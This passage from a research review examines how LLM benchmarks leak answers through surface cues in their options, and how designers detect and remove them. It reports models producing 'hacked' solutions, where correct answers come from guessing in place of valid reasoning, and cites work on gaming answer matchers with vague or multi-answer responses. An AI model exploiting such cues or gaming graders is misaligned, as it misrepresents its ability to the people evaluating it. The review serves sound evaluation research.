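TruthfulQA's creators replied that models prompted without examples were probably not using the rules. They had originally scored each option separately, so a model never saw the options together, but showing them together had since become common. They wrote a new version with one right and one wrong answer per question, choosing wrong answers that expressed the misconception and resembled the right ones in length and form where possible. Models' scores on the two versions correlated closely, and nearly all models scored higher on the new one. The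 creators argued that if the extra options had helped models narrow down the answer, capable models should have scored higher on the old version.

This argument ignores that guessing succeeds more often with two options than with five. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers. With two options, guessing on the rest brings its score to 80%. With five, it scores 68% by guessing, or 76% if the rules double its success on the questions it does not know. The model would still score higher on the two-option version, even though it benefited from the rules on the other. The close correlation is better evidence that no model gained much more from the rules than the others did, but all of them could have gained by a similar amount. The makers recommended the new version anyway, in case future models exploited the old one.

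The new version also has cues. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the options from half of the questions and tested it on the options from the other half. Without seeing any questions, it chose the right answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from knowledge, since a model can judge an option like "No, water cannot be turned into wine" to be true without the question. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model able to use such shortcuts might not use them when it can read the question.

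### Hiding the question and changing it

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) gave models both the question and the answer options. They built 820 paired questions from six benchmarks of everyday and scientific knowledge. The questions in each pair have the same two options but different right answers. For example, both might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with "the sun" right for one and "the rain" right for the other. A model that uses only the options can do no better than chance on these pairs.

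Twelve models ranked almost the same on these questions as on the original ones. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. So no model ranked high because it exploited the options more than the other models did. But the ranking would also stay the same if all the models relied on the options to a similar degree. The scores are hard to compare because the original questions had up to eight options.

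An option-only test, in which the model sees the options but not the question, measures whether the model can find the answer that way, not whether it does so when it sees the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave this test to twelve models, with no solved examples. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC questions right. They then read 180 reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before it answers, from three of the models. Some traces contained shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options or tried to work out the missing question. When they guessed an ARC question, the guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered incorrectly.

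Traces need not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers treat them as soft evidence. In one case they also changed the cue. A question about demonstrating a heat-releasing reaction offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine as the only item that does not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the bottle. This is good evidence that the model used the odd-one-out cue when it could not see the question. With the question in view, it might have picked the engine because it knew that engines burn fuel.

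*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to check benchmark items automatically. Three models answer each item from the options alone and then guess the question. The check flags an item as having a shortcut if the models find the right answer but guess a different question. On TruthfulQA, the models solved 83% of the items from the options, but the check flagged only 6%.

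The researchers then gave ten models the full questions from twelve benchmarks. If shortcuts raised scores, the models should have done better on the flagged items. Averaged over the benchmarks, they scored 73% on flagged items and 77% on the rest. The difference varied widely, from 60% on flagged items and 78% on the rest in TruthfulQA to 53% and 47% in SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Removing the flagged items left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. But scores were much higher on items that models could solve from the options alone, by any means, than on the others.

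That contrast supports the suspicion that predictable items are often just easier. A model that knows enough to reconstruct the question from the options can probably also answer it. The low scores on flagged items are weaker evidence against reliance, because the check leaves out items whose questions were easy to guess. It also flags items that the models answered correctly by luck. Three models guessing independently among four options would have a majority for the right answer on about 16% of items, and the check flagged 12% of MMLU. Many flagged items may therefore contain no cue, which would hide any effect of the cues in the others.

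### Correct answers by invalid methods

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines a different kind of shortcut, in difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Ren and colleagues call a solution hacked if its final answer is correct but it replaces the essential reasoning step with guessing or a search that does not establish the answer. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory they expected. But the model did not use a surface cue, and a mathematician might call its search sensible.

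A panel of language models judged 3,528 solutions from eleven models. Among answers marked correct, the panel judged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) to be hacked. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 21.0% and 23.7%. Weaker models generally had higher rates.

To check the panel, Ren and colleagues had scientists with doctorates label 300 solutions. The panel agreed with the scientists on 75% of them, missing 39% of the solutions they considered hacked and wrongly flagging 17% of the valid ones. Because misses outnumbered false alarms, Ren and colleagues present all their hacking rates as lower bounds. But if the same error rates held elsewhere, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacked. The 300 solutions deliberately included many that an earlier check had flagged, so the error rates may not apply to other solutions,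 which also leaves the lower-bound claim unsupported there.

Ren and colleagues also told three models not to use such shortcuts and allowed them to give up on problems they could not solve rigorously. This intervention provides stronger evidence of reliance than a comparison of item groups. Under the strictest instructions, the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems, the share of solutions that the panel flagged fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and validly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from hacked solutions.

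They infer that the models could not properly solve most of those problems, since otherwise valid solutions would have replaced the hacked ones. That is plausible for the hardest problems, although the models might have solved some problems if they had not had the option of giving up. On competition mathematics, which is somewhat easier, instructing the models to show that the answer was the only possible one raised the share of valid correct solutions from 51.9% to 56.2%, so they could apparently derive some answers that they had previously reached by a shortcut.

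## Designing and repairing benchmarks

Pacchiardi and colleagues make several recommendations for designers in their discussion. By their strict standard, a classifier limited to single words and word pairs should have a kappa close to zero. They point to animal and medical research as an example, because experimenters there vary, randomise and counterbalance the features that should not matter. In many medical trials, the experimenters also do not know who is receiving the treatment, so they cannot reveal it. Word counts are only one kind of cue, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also ask researchers to look for others, and they advise caution in interpreting scores on the affected benchmarks. A designer can look for cues before release by training a probe on the benchmark's own items, as Brown and colleagues propose.

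### Counterbalancing and its limits

Counterbalancing means arranging the items so that each irrelevant feature occurs equally often with each answer. Imagine a benchmark of reading comprehension in which every item gives a rule about a park and then asks whether Ana can bring her dog. If the answer is "no" whenever the rule contains "not", a model can get every item right by looking for that word. Adding a second question removes the cue:

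| Rule | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs may enter the park. | Can Ana bring her dog? | Yes |
| Dogs may not enter the park. | Can Ana bring her dog? | No |
| Dogs may enter the park. | Must Ana leave her dog behind? | No |
| Dogs may not enter the park. | Must Ana leave her dog behind? | Yes |

Every word and every pair of neighbouring words now occurs equally often with "yes" and "no", so a classifier that adds up word weights can do no better than chance. The designer would also vary the names, animals and places, and make sure, for example, that "yes" is not the correct answer more often for items that name Ana than for items that name Ben.

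A model could still learn that "not" together with "must" means "yes", without understanding either sentence. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky illustrate this with four training phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. A model that memorises these word pairs will probably call "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good".

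Designers can also balance pairs of words, then triples, and so on. But Schwartz and Stanovsky show that once every combination up to the length of the longest text is equally common with each label, the texts contain no information about the labels, so no model can learn anything from them. They also object to the aim of balancing. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader should assume that a recipient is happy unless the text suggests otherwise. A data set with as many unhappy recipients as happy ones would teach a model not to make this assumption.

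Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument is mainly about training data. It is weaker for test sets, because a model does not need to learn from them. A designer can also balance much more than single words before reaching the limit they describe. In the park example, an item could say that dogs may not enter on Sundays and that today is Monday, then ask whether Ana must leave her dog behind. A careful reader can work out that the answer is "no", even though the item contains both "not" and "must". Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend such richer contexts, and they grant that balancing removes some cues. But their point about sensible assumptions also applies to tests. If the unusual outcome is right half the time in a common-sense benchmark, the benchmark measures how well a model handles exceptions, and a model with good common sense might do badly on it.

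### Removing items with surface cues

Counterbalancing is easiest when a designer writes the items from scratch. For an existing benchmark, it is easier to delete the items that create the cue. In *Judging by the Cover*, published in September 2026, Foad Namjoo and colleagues deleted such items from the two-option version of TruthfulQA.

The probe is a logistic regression that classifies each answer as true or false without using the question. It uses six features: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, what share of it is hedging words such as "probably", how many words it has, their average length, and how varied they are. On the 790 pairs of answers, it classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation mattered most. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 of the true answers and in none of the false ones.

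Namjoo and colleagues rely mainly on a second measure, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.715 for TruthfulQA and 0.973 for the question-answering part of HaluEval, mostly because of answer length. Such a flaw can spread to other benchmarks. HaluBench, for example, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval. On PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, the AUC was only 0.509.

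The pruning algorithm, Audit-Prune, gives each pair of answers a score for how much it strengthens the overall pattern:

b = Σ |w_f| · |d_f|

Here d_f is the difference between the true and the false answer on feature f, in standard deviations, and w_f is the classifier's weight for that feature. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the benchmark as a whole. For example, true answers contain more negations on average, so a pair scores high if its true answer is that nothing will happen and its false answer describes a curse. If the false answer has the extra negation instead, that feature adds nothing to the pair's score.

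The algorithm removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier on the rest, recalculates the scores, and repeats until the AUC is no higher than 0.53. It then goes back through the removed pairs and restores any that do not push the AUC above this limit. Retraining matters because each removal changes which features predict the answer. When the researchers calculated the scores only once and removed pairs in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

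The resulting set has 476 pairs, on which the probe's accuracy is 52.2%. Because the algorithm chose the pairs to make this probe fail, that figure is not independent evidence that the set is free of cues. It also doesn't rule out cues in other features, such as those Chandak and colleagues' classifier used to score 83% from the full wording of the options. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that richer features might reveal more cues and that a probe limited to the answers misses any cue that depends on the question.

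To check whether the smaller set ranks models the same way, they scored 14 fairly small open models on both versions. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 means identical rankings. Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set. So pruning may have changed the ranking slightly more than removing the same number of pairs at random would, but the difference could be due to chance.

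Pruning also changed the mix of topics. It kept 14 of 16 pairs on misquotations but only 6 of 22 on superstitions, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 1 of 10 on politics. This is probably because the true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens. The researchers recognise that the negation is then part of the correct answer. Deleting such pairs removes some of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA is meant to test. Writing new pairs with affirmative true answers would avoid this loss, but someone would have to check the facts in each one.

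The most informative test reversed the cues. The researchers had a language model write 131 new pairs of true and false answers about misconceptions, then checked the facts themselves. The false answers open with a negation, contain a hedge and are 13 to 18 words long, while the true ones are plain statements of 7 to 10 words. For each of nine language models, the researchers then trained two classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using the model's internal representations. They trained one on all of TruthfulQA and the other on the pruned set.

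| Underlying model | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on the 476 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% |

These five classifiers improved significantly. The other four changed by −1.5 to +5.3 points, which could be chance. Scores far below 50%, such as 26.7%, are good evidence that a classifier had learned the cues, because guessing would do better. Two of the five were still below 50% after pruning, so pruning may not have removed everything that misled them. On 131 other pairs, written without regard to style, none of the nine classifiers changed significantly.

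The test shows that a model can learn the cues by training on the full benchmark, but it does not show that language models without such training rely on them.

### Filtering with a language model

A designer can discard the items that a language model solves without seeing the question, rather than list features by hand. Designers have long used similar filters. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which designers removed the items that the models of the day found easy, and larger models then solved the rest. HellaSwag was built with such a filter, and the best score on it rose from 47% at its release to 93% within about two years. Schwartz and Stanovsky take this as a sign that larger models find subtler cues, although the scores would also rise if the models had become better at the task.

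In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested whether a set filtered with one model is clean for others. He used 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine's commission for selecting judges had published for candidates to the appellate courts. Simple rules hardly work on these questions. The best rule based on length or position, choosing the option with the most words, is right 30.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The right answers are not simply copied from statutes either. A search of 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation singled out one option in only 19.6% of the items, and that option was wrong in about a third of those cases.

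Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, nevertheless scored 38.3% when it saw only the options. Ovcharov showed it each set of options in eight random orders, and it chose the right answer all eight times on 1,419 items. Random guessing would get fewer than one item right all eight times, on average. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong answer is "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code may recognise the first phrase and notice that the second is not legal language. Choosing the answer this way takes some knowledge of the law, but it does not show that a model can apply the law to a question.

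Ovcharov then discarded every item that Haiku got right in at least five of the eight trials. This left 8,128 items, on which Haiku scored 20.4% without the question. This was below chance because the filter had removed many of the items on which the option Haiku tended to choose was correct. Other models' scores fell much less.

To make the comparison fair, Ovcharov corrected for each model's tendency to favour certain answer positions. He calculated the score each model would get by chance, given how often it chose each position, much as Cohen's kappa does for labels. Llama 3.1 8B shows why this is necessary. It chose option A on 92% of the items, and A was correct on 29% of them.

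| Model | Score without the question | Expected from position alone | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used as the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Fourteen other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, scored within 3.1 points of what their position habits alone would produce. The filter removed some items that were easy for all the models. GPT-5.6 answered 78.9% of a sample of the removed items correctly without seeing the question, which implies a score of about 60% on the whole set before filtering. The filter therefore lowered its score by roughly nine points but left most of the problem.

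The questions have been public since July 2024, so the models might have memorized them. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it, which knowledge of the law would not help them do. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. When the question was withheld, neither model did better on the items whose wrong option it could reproduce than on the others. Memory is therefore an unlikely explanation for those two models, but Ovcharov does not report the same check for GPT-5.6, which had the largest difference.

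He also tried replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, so that every option would state real law. Sonnet's score without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. This was no improvement, because a score well below chance also means that the options contain information about the answer, which a model could exploit by avoiding whichever option looks best.

The same test found no sign that models could answer LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, from the options alone. In its 1,655 four-option items, the question lists several numbered statements and the options only refer to them, as in "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% without the question, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 80.8% and 64.2% with it. Options like these have no content for a model to recognise, but the statements themselves could still contain cues. If false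 statements tended to contain "always", for example, the test would miss this cue because it hides the statements along with the rest of the question.

Ovcharov notes that he filtered one set of questions with one model and that he had no scores from lawyers shown only the options. He advises designers to filter with models from several companies and accept that fewer items will remain. His results also show how little a surface audit can guarantee. A benchmark on which no rule about length or position works may still be half solvable without the question for a model that knows the subject. (He did not train a word-count classifier on the options, which might have found more than his simple rules did.)

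### Replacing the options with free answers

Chandak and colleagues doubt that designers can make options free of cues. They trained their option-only classifier on several benchmarks besides TruthfulQA, and it scored 87% on HellaSwag. Other researchers had corrected HellaSwag by selecting a better subset, GoldenSwag, on which models do worse when they see only the options and have not been trained on the benchmark. The trained classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag. The correction had removed the cues that models use without such training, but left cues that a model can learn from the benchmark.

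Adding more wrong options did not make the answers harder to predict either. MMLU has four options per question and its successor MMLU-Pro has ten, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo. The classifier scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would score 25% and 10%. Its gain over chance, as a share of the maximum possible gain, therefore rose from 0.19 to 0.34. For example, in one MMLU-Pro question about a change in entropy, the nine wrong options give a number with the unit J/K, while the right answer is 0 with no unit.

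Answer matching is an alternative to multiple choice. The model being tested answers the question without seeing any options, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. This is easier than grading without a reference, because the second model does not have to solve the problem.

They first tested the method on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems whose answers a program can check exactly. They measured how well each grading method agreed with the exact check using Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. Answer matching reached 0.97 with a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the matcher. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 when it had to grade without the reference answer. Multiple choice reached 0.26. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed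 with the exact check, the model being tested had picked the right option but could not produce the right answer without the options.

For questions with answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers graded about 800 model responses each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The better matchers, which are models that compare a response with the reference answer, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other. The graders also worked from the reference answers, so this agreement shows that models can compare two answers as people do, but it would not reveal a mistake in the reference.

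Answer matching costs no more to run than multiple choice. Across 17 models, most of the cost came from generating responses, which were longer when the model saw options. Models often solved the problem first, found that their answer was not on the list, and then started again or went through the options one by one. The matcher added little to the cost, and with Llama 4 Scout as the matcher, the total could be lower than for multiple choice.

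The larger drawback is that many questions have to be discarded. Some make no sense without their options, such as those that ask which of the following is true, and others have several correct answers. A first filter kept about 5,500 of the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, and the human graders then accepted 493 of a sample of 800. Law, psychology and history lost the most. Chandak and colleagues therefore suggest writing new questions with a single short answer, or supplying a list of acceptable answers.

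Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the answer matcher. Their instructions let a response contain more than the reference answer, so a model might score higher by listing several possible answers. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) examines this strategy, along with vague and long-winded responses. Until the risk is better understood, Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, since a model that does well only under answer matching would look suspicious.

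Removing the answer options would do little to fix the benchmarks that Pacchiardi and colleagues studied. Each of the nineteen benchmarks has the same options for every item, such as "yes" and "no", so the cues their classifiers found must be in the rest of the text. A model can use those cues equally well whether it writes "yes" or selects it from a list. Designers of such benchmarks have to change or remove the items themselves.
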